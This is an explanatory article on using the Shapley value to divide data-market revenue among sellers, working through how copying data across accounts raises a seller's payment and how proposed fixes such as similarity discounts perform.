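# Dividing revenue among data sellers by the Shapley value when data can be copied for free

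## How a data market divides what buyers pay

A data market is a platform that pools data from many sellers, trains a machine-learning model on the pool for a buyer, and divides the buyer's payment among the sellers. The division is hard because datasets overlap and complement one another, so a dataset's worth depends on what else is in the pool. The usual solution is the Shapley value, a rule for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) says it has since become a central concept of cooperative game theory, which studies mathematically what groups can achieve together and how they share it. *ZK-VALUE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "de facto standard" for paying data providers. But data can be copied for free, and a seller who submits the same dataset under several accounts can raise their total Shapley payment.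 Researchers have proposed several changes to the rule to remove that gain.

Most trade in training data does not yet work like this. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) documents deals from 2020 to 2025 that use five pricing mechanisms, ranging from per-unit licences to commissioned datasets. Most of these deals pay the original creators nothing. But revenue sharing is growing. Quartz (2026) reports that ProRata, an AI search startup, pays publishers half the revenue from its product Gist.AI, which requires a way to divide that half among them.

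### Shops, a logistics firm and a forecast

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019), in *A Marketplace for Data*, design such a market in full and explain it with an example from inventory planning. Shops sell minute-by-minute records of their foot traffic, with customers' identities removed. A logistics firm wants to forecast demand for the goods it stores. It has good reason to think foot traffic data would help, but it cannot tell in advance which shops' records will be useful, so it cannot sensibly bid on them one by one. It does know how much a bad forecast costs, say 10,000 dollars a week for being 10% over or under capacity.

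So the firm bids on accuracy instead. It gives the market its past demand figures and an offer, such as 1,000 dollars for each percentage point of improvement. The market compares the bid with its current price to decide which foot-traffic data to use, and adds noise to the data if the bid is below the price. It then fits a model, measures how much the forecasts improved, and charges only for that improvement. It divides the money among the shops and updates its price for the next buyer. The firm receives forecasts but never sees the underlying records.

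In this design, the shops cannot improve their data, do not know what task it will be used for, have no privacy concerns and want as much revenue as possible. Their only choice is how many times to submit the data.

To divide the money, the market needs to know what the data would have been worth in other combinations. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ accounts that supply data, an account being an identity under which someone submits it. A coalition is any subset $S$ of those accounts. The value function $v$ assigns each coalition a number $v(S)$, usually the accuracy or revenue that its pooled data produces, with $v(\emptyset)=0$ for no data at all. Some rescaling may come first: for a yes-or-no prediction that a coin toss gets right half the time, Agarwal and colleagues count 50% accuracy as zero and 100% as one. The marginal contribution of account $i$ to a coalition $S$ that does not contain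 it is the change in value when its data joins:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S).$$

Suppose three shops, A, B and C, each have one account. A and B stand on the same street and see many of the same customers, while C is across town. The following values are invented, in thousands of dollars, at the firm's offer of 1,000 dollars a point:

| Coalition | Value |
|---|---|
| A alone | 7 |
| B alone | 6 |
| C alone | 5 |
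| A and B | 8 |
| A and C | 9 |
| B and C | 8 |
| A, B and C | 10 |

The prices the three datasets would fetch alone add up to 18, but together the datasets fetch only 10, because much of the information in each is also in the others. Each shop's data also adds no more value to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. A value function with these diminishing returns is called submodular.

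(Agarwal and colleagues actually charge the buyer somewhat less than bid times improvement, using a formula from auction theory that removes the temptation to understate the bid. This changes the size of the pot and not the method of division. If the market collects an amount $R$, it can pay each account $R$ times its share of $v(N)$.)

### The Shapley value

Imagine that the accounts join the pool one at a time, and that each receives whatever its data adds on arrival. The result depends heavily on who comes early, which is unfair, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

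$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\Big).$$

Here $\pi$ runs through all $n!$ joining orders, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of accounts that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Three shops have six orders:

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 1 | 5 |
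| C, B, A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 3 |

In the fifth row, for instance, C arrives first and adds 5. A then adds 4, raising the value from 5 to 9, and B adds the last 1. Averaging over all the rows gives A 4,000 of the firm's 10,000 dollars, and B and C 3,000 each. B's data is worth more than C's by itself, but B earns no more than C because another seller's data is much the same as B's.

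Several orders put the same accounts ahead of a given shop, so one can group them and write the same average as a sum over coalitions:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big).$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For shop A, it is 2/6 when nobody comes before A, 1/6 when only B does, 1/6 when only C does, and 2/6 when both do.

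The case for this particular average rests on four axioms:

- Balance, also known as efficiency or budget balance: the payments add up to exactly $v(N)$. Every row of the table adds up to 10, so the averages do too.
- Symmetry: two accounts that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same payment.
- Zero payment for zero contribution: an account whose data adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
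- Additivity: if the value function is the sum of two others, each account's payment is the sum of its payments under the two. A shop whose data serves forecasts for two warehouses earns the same whether the market divides the two payments separately or as one.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. (Shapley listed three, the first of which covered both balance and the zero payment, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* shows.) Anyone who wants to change the rule to discourage copying must therefore give up at least one axiom, or change the value function or the set of players to which the rule applies.

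Computing the Shapley value exactly requires the value of all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ accounts, and finding each coalition's value can require training another model. A market with more than a handful of accounts therefore has to estimate the Shapley value from a sample.

### Semivalues

Balance is the axiom that researchers have been most willing to drop. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, asked which rules remain if one keeps the other requirements on the Shapley value and does not insist that payments exhaust the total. They called these rules semivalues. A semivalue averages an account's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition:

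$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_{|S|}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big),$$

where the weights are non-negative and add up to one over all the coalitions in the sum. Dubey and colleagues proved that the Shapley value is the only semivalue with budget balance. Their interest was partly in measuring a player's prospects in a game, where nothing has to add up. For fair division they regarded balance as "a natural requirement".

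Two other semivalues matter for data markets. The Banzhaf value, also used to measure voting power, gives every coalition of the other accounts the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$. The leave-one-out value puts all the weight on the largest such coalition, so an account receives $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$, the value lost when the market removes that account's data from the full pool.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, compare the rules by first averaging an account's marginal contributions within each coalition size. Shop A adds 7 to an empty pool, an average of 3 when one other shop is already in it, and 2 when both are. The Shapley value weights the three sizes equally, which gives 4. The Banzhaf value weights each size by its number of coalitions. There is one empty coalition, two with one shop and one with both, so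 the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives 3.75. With many accounts, the Banzhaf weights form a bell curve around the middle sizes.

Semivalues can also be described by the average amount that account $i$ adds when every other account is present independently with the same probability $t$, between 0 and 1. By a theorem of Dubey and colleagues, each semivalue corresponds to one way of choosing $t$. Setting $t=1/2$ gives the Banzhaf value, $t=1$ gives leave-one-out, and drawing $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value. At $t=0$ each account receives what its data is worth alone, so the market in the example would have to pay out 18 when it has only 10.

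| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Banzhaf | 3.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 9.25 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Leave-one-out is an intuitive measure of what a dataset contributes and needs only $n+1$ trained models, but it can undervalue datasets that overlap. Suppose two shops hold identical records, and either shop's records alone would earn the full 10. Removing one shop loses nothing, so leave-one-out pays each shop zero. Agarwal and colleagues use a case like this to reject the rule, because it can pay nothing for extremely valuable data. The Shapley value pays each shop 5, since each comes first in half of the orders in which they can join the pool, and with only two accounts the Banzhaf value does the same. Neither shop need have cheated, because honest duplicates (identical or nearly identical data that different sellers hold independently)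 can easily arise when many people record the same world.

Leave-one-out pays too much when datasets are complementary, meaning they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose one seller holds the English half of a translation corpus and another holds the French half. Together the halves are worth 10, but neither is worth anything alone. Removing either destroys the whole value, so leave-one-out would pay 10 to each seller, and the market would owe 20. James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who has worked on Shapley values for data, makes the general criticism that leave-one-out misses the interactions between data points, in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

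Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, raise a similar objection to both extremes, leave-one-out and payment of stand-alone value. A small dataset may be worth little alone but contain what several other parties lack. If it becomes more useful to a coalition of intermediate size, neither rule pays its owner more. This seems a fair reason to consider intermediate sizes, both for datasets that resemble others and for rare ones, but it does not settle how much weight each size should get.

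### Two ways in which data is free to copy

A shop can open another account and upload the same records again at no cost. If the extra copy doesn't change the forecasts, the logistics firm pays no more than before. But the Shapley formula divides the payment among accounts, regardless of who owns them, so the shop's combined payment can rise at its neighbours' expense. Submitting copies of one's own data under additional accounts is called replication. Hiding the records from buyers, as Agarwal and colleagues do, protects sellers against resale by others, but it doesn't prevent replication, because the owner already has the records.

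Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, trace the difficulty to the Shapley axioms' assumption that the players are fixed in advance. In a data market, sellers determine the number of players by choosing how to split their data and under whose name to submit each piece. A payment rule therefore influences what people submit as well as measuring what it is worth.

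Data is also free to copy for those who use it. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, start from the observation that data is non-rival, meaning that any number of firms can use it at once without diminishing it. After one firm has trained a model on a million labelled images, all of the images are still there for another firm to train on. The trained model is also non-rival. In Jones and Tonetti's example, the same data trains an algorithm that can drive one car, a thousand or a million.

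Because a model can be copied for free, sellers can be paid in models instead of money. The firm's 10,000 dollars are rival, so a dollar that goes to A cannot also go to B or C. Sim and colleagues consider parties such as hospitals, which mainly want better predictions and may have no source of cash to share, and give each party a trained model as its reward. No single model can be worth more than $v(N)$, the value of a model trained on all the data, but the rewards together can be worth much more. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) makes the same point against classical cooperative game theory, which assumes that rewards cannot be replicated.

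Data is non-rival, since one buyer's use doesn't stop another's, but a dataset can be worth less to a buyer when competitors have it too. A hedge fund may lose most of the profit from a predictive dataset if a rival gets the same one, so it might pay a premium to be the only buyer. Agarwal and colleagues leave this out of their model by letting buyers arrive one at a time.

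## Why copying raises a seller's Shapley payment

Suppose two sellers, A and B, hold identical data, and the market has one unit of revenue to divide. The Shapley value gives each of them half. If A opens a second account and submits the same data again, there are three accounts with identical data. Symmetry requires the same payment for all three, and balance requires the payments to add up to one, so each account receives 1/3. A collects 2/3 from its two accounts, while B's payment falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Agarwal and colleagues use this example to show that the Shapley axioms are not enough for goods that anyone can copy for free.

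With $n$ sellers of identical data, each starts with a share of $1/n$. If one of them submits $k$ copies, the market has $n+k$ accounts, of which the copier owns $k+1$, so the copier's share changes as follows:

$$\frac{1}{n}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{k+1}{n+k}.$$

Among ten such sellers, a single copy raises the copier's share from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%. Nine copies raise it to 10/19, or about 53%, and it approaches 100% as the number of copies grows. Revenue is unchanged, so the copier's whole gain comes from the other nine sellers. If they all respond with nine copies each, everyone is back at 10%, but the market now has 100 accounts to evaluate instead of ten.

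A seller can also gain by copying data that someone else collected. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses the term "copier attack" for taking part of someone else's pay by copying their work. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) considers a firm that packages other people's data and is meant to improve it. If the firm merely duplicates the whole dataset, the duplicates receive exactly half of the total Shapley value, leaving the other half for the people who created the data.

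### Sellers whose data differ

Most sellers' datasets overlap only in part. Han and colleagues prove that copying pays in this case too, under two assumptions:

- Diminishing returns: the value function is submodular, as it is for the three shops.
- Redundant copies: a copy is worth as much as the original to a coalition that has neither, and adds nothing to a coalition that already has one of them.

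Let $T_i(k)$ be the combined Shapley payment to seller $i$'s $k+1$ accounts after $k$ copies. Han and colleagues show that this total never falls as the seller adds copies, that each copy adds no more than the one before it, and that

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}T_i(k)=v(\{i\}).$$

As a seller adds more copies of their data, their total Shapley payment approaches what the data would be worth if nobody else had supplied any. Han and colleagues call a payment rule replication-robust if a seller's total payment does not rise when they copy their data. The Shapley value is not replication-robust.

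A seller can therefore gain at most the difference between $v(\{i\})$ and their honest Shapley payment. This difference is large when other sellers' data is a close substitute for theirs. If a seller's data adds the same amount to every coalition, the honest payment equals $v(\{i\})$ and the seller gains nothing by copying.

### How copying shifts the weights

The Shapley value pays each account the average, over all joining orders, of what its data adds to the accounts that joined earlier. When a seller copies their data into several accounts, only the first of these to join earns anything in a given order, because the others then add nothing. A seller with more accounts tends to have one that joins early, when the pool is still small and new data adds the most value. A seller with a single account has, on average, half of the $n-1$ other sellers' accounts ahead of it. If the seller adds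 $k$ copies, the average number ahead of their first account to join falls to $(n-1)/(k+2)$.

Han and colleagues express this through the weights on different coalition sizes. Let $z_i(c)$ be the average amount that seller $i$'s data adds to a coalition of $c$ other sellers' accounts. Then

$$T_i(k)=\sum_{c=0}^{n-1}p_k(c)\,z_i(c),\qquad p_k(c)=\frac{k+1}{n+k}\cdot\frac{\binom{n-1}{c}}{\binom{n+k-1}{c}}.$$

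The weight $p_k(c)$ is the probability that exactly $c$ of the other sellers' accounts arrive before the first of the copier's. Without copying, every coalition size has weight $1/n$. After $k$ copies, the weight on the empty coalition is $(k+1)/(n+k)$. This is also the copier's share when all sellers have identical data, because only the first account to arrive then earns anything.

Copying leaves the averages $z_i(c)$ as they were and changes only the weights. Under the Shapley value, the weights still add up to one after any number of copies, so whatever larger coalitions lose, smaller ones gain. (Under other semivalues, the sum can shrink.)

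Han and colleagues give an example with three players, one of whom copies. That player's data adds 3 to an empty pool, 2 on average when one other player is present, and 1 when both are. The weights and the copier's total payment change as follows:

| Copies | Weight with no others present | Weight with one other | Weight with both others | Copier's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
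| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 7/3 |
| 2 | 3/5 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 5/2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4/15 | 1/15 | 13/5 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

After one copy, for instance, the total is $3\cdot\tfrac12+2\cdot\tfrac13+1\cdot\tfrac16=\tfrac73$. The first copy adds 1/3, the second 1/6 and the third 1/10.

The proof for a single copy generalises what happens between the first two rows, where a weight of 1/6 moves from the largest coalition to the empty one. With $n$ sellers, the first copy changes the weight on size $c$ by

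$$\frac{n-1-2c}{n(n+1)}.$$

The change in weight is positive for coalitions with fewer than half of the other accounts. Each of these sizes pairs with a larger one, such as none with all, or one with all but one, and the change at the larger size is negative by the same amount. With diminishing returns, the seller's average contribution at the smaller size in each pair is at least as large as at the larger size, so copying cannot lower the seller's total payment.

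### Who loses

The three shops selling foot-traffic data, of which A and B share a street, show where the money comes from. If A alone copies, the Shapley payments in dollars are:

| A's accounts | A's total | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 4,833 | 2,417 | 2,750 |
| 3 | 5,300 | 2,100 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 6,318 | 1,432 | 2,250 |
| Limit | 7,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Most of A's gain comes out of B's payment, because B's records add little value once A's are in the pool, and A's copies make it more likely that A's data enters the pool before B's. When a seller copies their data, the sellers with the most similar data therefore lose the most.

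Because each additional copy brings in less, even a modest cost per account would limit copying, though it might not prevent it. If each extra account cost 500 dollars, A would still profit from the first copy, which brings in 833 dollars, but not from the second, which brings in only 467.

### When copying backfires

Without diminishing returns, the same shift in weights can work against the copier. Take the two halves of a translation corpus, which are worth 10 together and nothing apart. Each seller's honest Shapley payment is 5. If the seller of the English half adds a copy, the English data earns the 10 only when the French half arrives before both English accounts. This happens in a third of the orders, so the English seller's total falls to 3.33 and the French seller's rises to 6.67. The copier has moved towards the front of a queue in which only the last place pays. (Sellers of complementary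 data can gain in another way, by dividing their data among several accounts without copying any of it.)

Whether copying pays therefore depends partly on how common diminishing returns are. Han and colleagues tested this on three standard tasks. One was predicting the type of forest cover from measurements such as elevation, and the other two were classifying images from the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet collections. On average, each seller's data added less to larger coalitions, and copies added almost nothing to coalitions so large that they had to contain another copy. The copier's share of the Shapley payments rose with the number of copies in every setting. However, the experiments had only four to six sellers, and the researchers chose how to divide the data among them.

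Two other groups found the same effect. In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek gave one party handwritten 0s and 8s and another party 2s and 8s, and trained a model to tell the three digits apart. As the second party added up to four copies, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. Burnat and Davidson simulated a market with eight sellers, one of whom spread duplicates of its data over extra accounts. This multiplied the seller's Shapley payment by an average of 1.74 over 50 runs. Dividing the data among three accounts without duplicates already multiplied the payment by 1.60, so copying accounted for only part of the increase.

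### When copies change the trained model

The theorem assumes that adding a copy has no effect on a model that already has the original. Agarwal and colleagues likewise assume that a copy doesn't change the model's accuracy, and they argue that this holds for essentially all machine-learning algorithms. In their market, each seller's data is like a column in a table, such as one shop's foot traffic minute by minute, and a second identical column adds no information.

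In other markets, sellers supply additional rows, such as labelled images. Some models ignore copied rows too, such as Ohrimenko and colleagues' example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the single most similar training example. Usually, though, training minimises the average error over all examples. Copying the whole pool leaves that average unchanged, as in Zheng and colleagues' packager example. But if only one seller's examples are copied so that each appears ten times, each counts ten times as much as anyone else's.

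Ohrimenko and colleagues measured how copying affects a model's accuracy. Ten parties each supplied 1,000 images of a different handwritten digit, and one of them then added up to 50 copies of its images. When the party with the 0s added copies, accuracy on 0s rose at first and then levelled off. Copying the 4s slightly reduced accuracy on 0s. Overall accuracy fell only slightly in both cases, so the assumption held approximately even with extreme copying.

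Copying a few selected examples may distort the data more than copying a whole dataset. *LAVA* (2023) measures a dataset's usefulness by how closely its distribution matches that of the buyer's validation data, which the market uses to test the model. Repeating a whole dataset five times did not change this measure, but copying one valuable example many times would unbalance the training data, so it would match the validation data less closely.

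Sometimes the extra weight helps, for instance when the copied examples represent a group that is underrepresented in the pool, and the copies then earn something for a real improvement. Han and colleagues bound this extra income for copies that a seller alters slightly to avoid detection. If no copy adds more than $\epsilon$ to a coalition that already has another copy, the seller's $k+1$ accounts receive at most $(k+1)\epsilon$ more than they would with exact, redundant copies.

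If the extra weight makes the model worse, revenue falls, but copying can still be profitable. Suppose that a second copy of shop A's records makes the forecast half a percentage point less accurate whenever B's or C's data is also in the pool. At 1,000 dollars a point, this leaves 500 dollars less to divide. Under the Shapley value, A's two accounts bear 5/6 of this loss, because the arrival of one of them causes it in 5/6 of the joining orders. A therefore loses 417 of the 833 dollars gained by copying and keeps the other 417. B and C together lose 917 dollars, and the logistics firm gets a worse forecast. Copying stops being profitable for A only if it reduces the forecast's accuracy by a full percentage point.

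A market can protect the model by deleting duplicates before training, but this doesn't protect the payments if every account still counts as a separate player. Deletion makes the assumption that copies are redundant exactly true. Burnat and Davidson point out that duplicates can also distort the final model even under a payment rule that removes the copier's gain, if the market trains the model on the raw submissions.

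## Discounting data that resembles other data

A market could discourage copying by paying less for data that resembles other data in the pool. Agarwal and colleagues proposed such a market in *A Marketplace for Data*. It estimates each account's Shapley value, then reduces that value according to how closely the account's data resembles other accounts' data. The market doesn't need to know who owns which account.

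### The discounted Shapley value

Their goal is a slightly relaxed form of replication-robustness. Let $P_i(k)$ be seller $i$'s combined payment after $k$ copies, as a share of revenue. A payment rule is $\epsilon$-robust to replication if, for every seller and every number of copies,

$$P_i(k)\le P_i(0)+\epsilon.$$

The allowance $\epsilon$ covers the error from estimating Shapley values with a sample of joining orders.

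Agarwal and colleagues' wording of the condition also covers cases in which several sellers copy at once, which is too much to ask. For instance, when the owner of one half of a translation corpus copies that half, the owner of the other half earns more without doing anything. A discount for similarity wouldn't cancel that increase if the two halves look nothing alike. The condition makes more sense as a limit on what a seller can gain from their own copies while everyone else's accounts stay the same.

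The payment to account $i$ is its estimated Shapley value times a discount:

$$\tilde\phi_i=\phi_i\,\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}s(i,j)\Big).$$

Here $s(i,j)$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1, with identical datasets scoring 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the discount. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem uses $\lambda=\log 2$ (about 0.69). The discount factor is then $2^{-S}$, where $S$ is the total similarity, so each further account with identical data halves the payment.

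With two sellers of identical data and one unit of revenue, each Shapley value is 1/2 and each account has a total similarity of 1, so A and B receive 1/4 each. The other half of the revenue stays unpaid, even though both sellers are honest. If A submits one copy of its data under a second account, each of the three accounts has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a total similarity of 2, and so receives 1/12. A collects 1/6 from its two accounts. Copying therefore reduces A's income by a third and B's by two thirds.

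For the three shops, suppose that A and B, on the same street, have a similarity of 0.8, and that C has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. Payments in dollars, before and after A makes one copy, are:

| Shop | Total similarity, no copies | Payment | Total similarity per account, one copy | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 1,208 |
| B | 1.0 | 1,500 | 1.8 | 694 |
| C | 0.4 | 2,274 | 0.6 | 1,814 |

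A loses 792 dollars from this copy, whereas it would have gained 833 under the plain Shapley value. The discount also changes the ranking of the honest shops. C has the most distinctive data and now earns the most, whereas the plain Shapley value pays it less than A and the same as B. Agarwal and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it gives sellers a reason to offer data that is useful for many tasks and that nobody else has.

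The method also works with any estimate of the Shapley value, and the market can compute the similarities once and reuse them for every buyer.

### Testing the proof

Agarwal and colleagues' theorem is that with $\lambda=\log 2$ and enough sampled joining orders, the discounted rule is $\epsilon$-robust with any desired probability below 1. The theorem assumes that copies don't change the model's accuracy, but it doesn't assume diminishing returns, so it is meant to cover complementary data as well.

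The main idea is simple. After $k$ copies, a seller has $k+1$ accounts. Each has a similarity of 1 to the $k$ others, which multiplies its payment by a further $2^{-k}$, and each resembles other sellers' data exactly as much as the original did. Let $\phi$ be the original's Shapley value before copying and $\phi'$ the Shapley value of each account afterwards. Leaving aside sampling error, copying doesn't pay if

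$$(k+1)\,2^{-k}\,\phi'\le\phi.$$

The factor $(k+1)2^{-k}$ is 1 for one copy, 3/4 for two and 1/2 for three, and keeps falling. It is therefore enough to show that no copy has a higher Shapley value than the original had, or $\phi'\le\phi$.

One step of the published proof uses a stronger bound, that each account's Shapley value is at most the seller's value before copying divided by the seller's number of accounts, $\phi'\le\phi/(k+1)$. This bound fails in the two-seller example, where it would require 1/3 to be at most 1/4. If it were true, copying would never raise a seller's total Shapley payment, and no discount would be needed.

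The error does not affect the proof's conclusion, because the next line drops the division and uses only $\phi'\le\phi$. This weaker bound holds whenever adding data never lowers a coalition's value. To see why, take any joining order that includes the copies, and delete all of the seller's accounts except one. If that account came before the seller's others, it earned what the original would earn in the shortened order. If it came after one of them, it earned nothing, which is no more than the original would earn. Averaging over all orders gives $\phi'\le\phi$. An appendix to the same paper gives a sharper bound, $\phi'\le\frac{n}{n+k}\phi$ for $n$ sellers, which holds with equality in the two-seller example.

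If data can make a coalition worse, the theorem can fail. Suppose B's data is worth 10 alone, A's noisy data is worth 6 alone, and together they are worth only 6. A's data adds 6 when it arrives first and subtracts 4 when it arrives after B's, so its Shapley value is 1. If A also sells a copy through a second account, one of A's accounts comes first in two thirds of the orders, and their Shapley values add up to 2.67. The extra discount halves this to 1.33, so A still gains a third by copying. The market could avoid this case by leaving out data that makes the forecast worse.

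### How steep the discount has to be

Agarwal and colleagues also ask which other discounts would work. Let an account with total similarity $x$ to the rest receive $f(x)$ times its Shapley value. Their condition is that for every $x\ge 0$ and every whole number of copies $k$,

$$(k+1)\,f(x+k)\le f(x).$$

A seller who makes $k$ copies has $k+1$ times as many accounts, and each account's total similarity rises by $k$, so the discount factor must fall fast enough to offset the extra accounts. The function $2^{-x}$ does, and for a single copy it offsets the extra account exactly.

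A gentler and perhaps more natural choice is $f(x)=1/(1+x)$, which divides a payment by the number of accounts with the same data. This removes the gain from copying if nobody else has similar data, because each of the $k+1$ accounts then receives $1/(k+1)$ of its Shapley value. But it fails if $x$ is already positive before the copying. Suppose three honest sellers hold identical data. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3 and receives a third of that, or 1/9. If one of them makes a copy, there are four accounts with Shapley values of 1/4, and each receives 1/16. The copier now collects 1/8 from two accounts, up from 1/9. The discount is too small because the copier has doubled their number of accounts, while the number of identical datasets has grown only from three to four.

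The condition is sufficient when data never makes a coalition worse. Agarwal and colleagues say that it is also necessary, but that is true only if the same discount must work in markets of every size. By their own sharper bound, a market with $n$ sellers needs only

$$\frac{n(k+1)}{n+k}\,f(x+k)\le f(x).$$

With two sellers, each duplicate would only need to reduce the payment by a quarter instead of a half. As $n$ grows, the fraction approaches $k+1$, so the condition approaches the original one. An anonymous market can't rely on the milder condition anyway, because its operator doesn't know how many separate sellers are behind the accounts.

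Agarwal and colleagues argue that exponential discounts are the mildest that prevent gains from copying. They relax the problem by letting the number of copies, $k$, be any positive number, including a fraction. Rearranging the condition and letting $k$ shrink to zero gives $f'(x)\le -f(x)$. A function that satisfies this inequality never exceeds $f(0)e^{-x}$.

This explains the exponential shape, but it requires $\lambda=1$, a stronger discount than the theorem's $\lambda=\log 2$. With $\lambda=\log 2$, the discount is $2^{-x}$, which fails the relaxed condition because half a copy would multiply the payment by $1.5\times2^{-0.5}$, or about 1.06.

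With $k=1$, the condition requires each additional identical dataset to at least halve the payment. An account with $m$ exact duplicates that resembles nothing else can therefore keep at most $2^{-m}$ of its Shapley value, which is exactly what the theorem's discount leaves it. Milder discounts exist when the total similarity $x$ is not a whole number. For example, halving the payment each time $x$ reaches another whole number, and leaving it unchanged in between, also meets the condition and is never harsher than $2^{-x}$. But a seller could easily get around that discount by altering each copy slightly, so the smooth exponential is a sensible choice even though it isn't strictly the mildest.

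### What counts as similar

The whole method depends on the similarity score. Agarwal and colleagues require four things of it:

- It lies between 0 and 1.
- It equals 1 only for identical data.
- It is the same in both directions.
- One minus the score behaves like a distance, so that going from one dataset to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality).

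They offer two examples. The first is cosine similarity, which treats each dataset as a list of numbers and measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction:

$$s(X,Y)=\frac{|\langle X,Y\rangle|}{\|X\|\,\|Y\|}.$$

This breaks two of the four requirements. If a shop multiplies all its figures by ten, the result still scores 1 against the original, even though the two aren't identical. The triangle inequality also fails. Suppose one dataset counts a shop's weekday customers, with zeros at weekends, another counts only its weekend customers, and a third counts both. If the weekday and weekend vectors have the same magnitude, each scores 0.71 against the combined one, a distance of 0.29. But they score 0 against each other, a distance of 1, which is more than the other two distances added together.

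Neither failure undermines the theorem, because its proof relies only on three facts: exact copies score 1 against each other, a copy scores the same as the original against any other data, and no score is negative. Giving rescaled data a score of 1 is useful, since figures in cents carry the same information as figures in dollars. A market designer who wants the triangle inequality can use the angle between the two lists instead of its cosine.

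A more practical problem is that cosine similarity measures from zero rather than from the average, so customer counts, which are never negative, can get a high score even when they are unrelated. If two shops each have either 10 or 12 customers a minute, with unrelated ups and downs, their cosine similarity is about 0.99, and each would lose almost half its payment because of the other. Subtracting each shop's average first brings the score down to 0.

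The second example uses the Hellinger distance to compare the distributions of values in two datasets. This comparison ignores the order of the values. A shop that is busy in the morning and one that is equally busy in the evening can have the same distribution of customers per minute, and so a similarity of 1, even though a forecaster would want both datasets.

Whichever similarity measure the market chooses, it compares the datasets only with each other, not with what the buyer wants to predict. Datasets can be similar and still complementary. For example, the number of people entering a large shop each minute is close to the number leaving, but the difference between them is the change in the number of people inside. If a buyer needs that difference, neither series may be worth much alone, while the two together are worth the full price. The discount would still cut both payments nearly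 in half.

The discount can also break symmetry, although Agarwal and colleagues say that every Shapley axiom except balance still holds to within $\epsilon$. Data that contributes nothing is still paid nothing, and additivity holds because the discount is the same for every task. To see how symmetry can fail, suppose datasets X and Y each have a correlation of 0.6 with demand, and Z has a correlation of 0.3. X is uncorrelated with Z, while Y has a correlation of 0.8 with it. Let a coalition's value be the share of the variation in demand that a linear regression explains. X and Y are then each worth 36% alone, and either one together with Z is worth 45%. They make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, so symmetry requires equal payments. But if the similarity score is the absolute correlation, X receives $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.74, times as much as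 Y.

Many slight resemblances can also add up to a large discount. In a market with 100 accounts, an account with a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others has a total similarity of 9.9, which reduces its payment to about a thousandth of its Shapley value.

Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, make a similar criticism: the discount penalises data that is naturally correlated as well as data that someone has copied. They tested the rule on simulated output from wind farms in South Carolina, all within 150 kilometres of one another. One farm bought forecasts of its own output an hour ahead, and six others sold their recent measurements. When one seller copied its data, its discounted payment fell with each copy, as the theorem predicts. But it was also considerably lower than under the other rules they tried, because neighbouring farms get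 much the same wind. (The formula they print also counts each dataset's similarity to itself. If their code does the same, it lowers every discounted payment by a further constant factor, and the gap is partly an artefact.)

Instead of reducing payments gradually, Burnat and Davidson use a similarity cut-off to decide which pieces of data count as the same, then group those pieces before computing any payments. This avoids discounting data that is only loosely related, but the market has to choose the cut-off. Burnat and Davidson tried cosine cut-offs on photographs and news articles and found that the effect reversed between the two, which they attribute to the different scales of the numerical representations. A cut-off that works for images may therefore be wrong for text.

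### Copying to harm a rival

The theorem limits what copiers can gain, but not what they can do to others. In the two-seller example, the shares of revenue after more copies are:

| A's copies | A's total | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 1.3% |

With the discount, each copy reduces the rival's payment more. A's first copy cuts B's payment by two thirds, compared with one third under the plain Shapley value.

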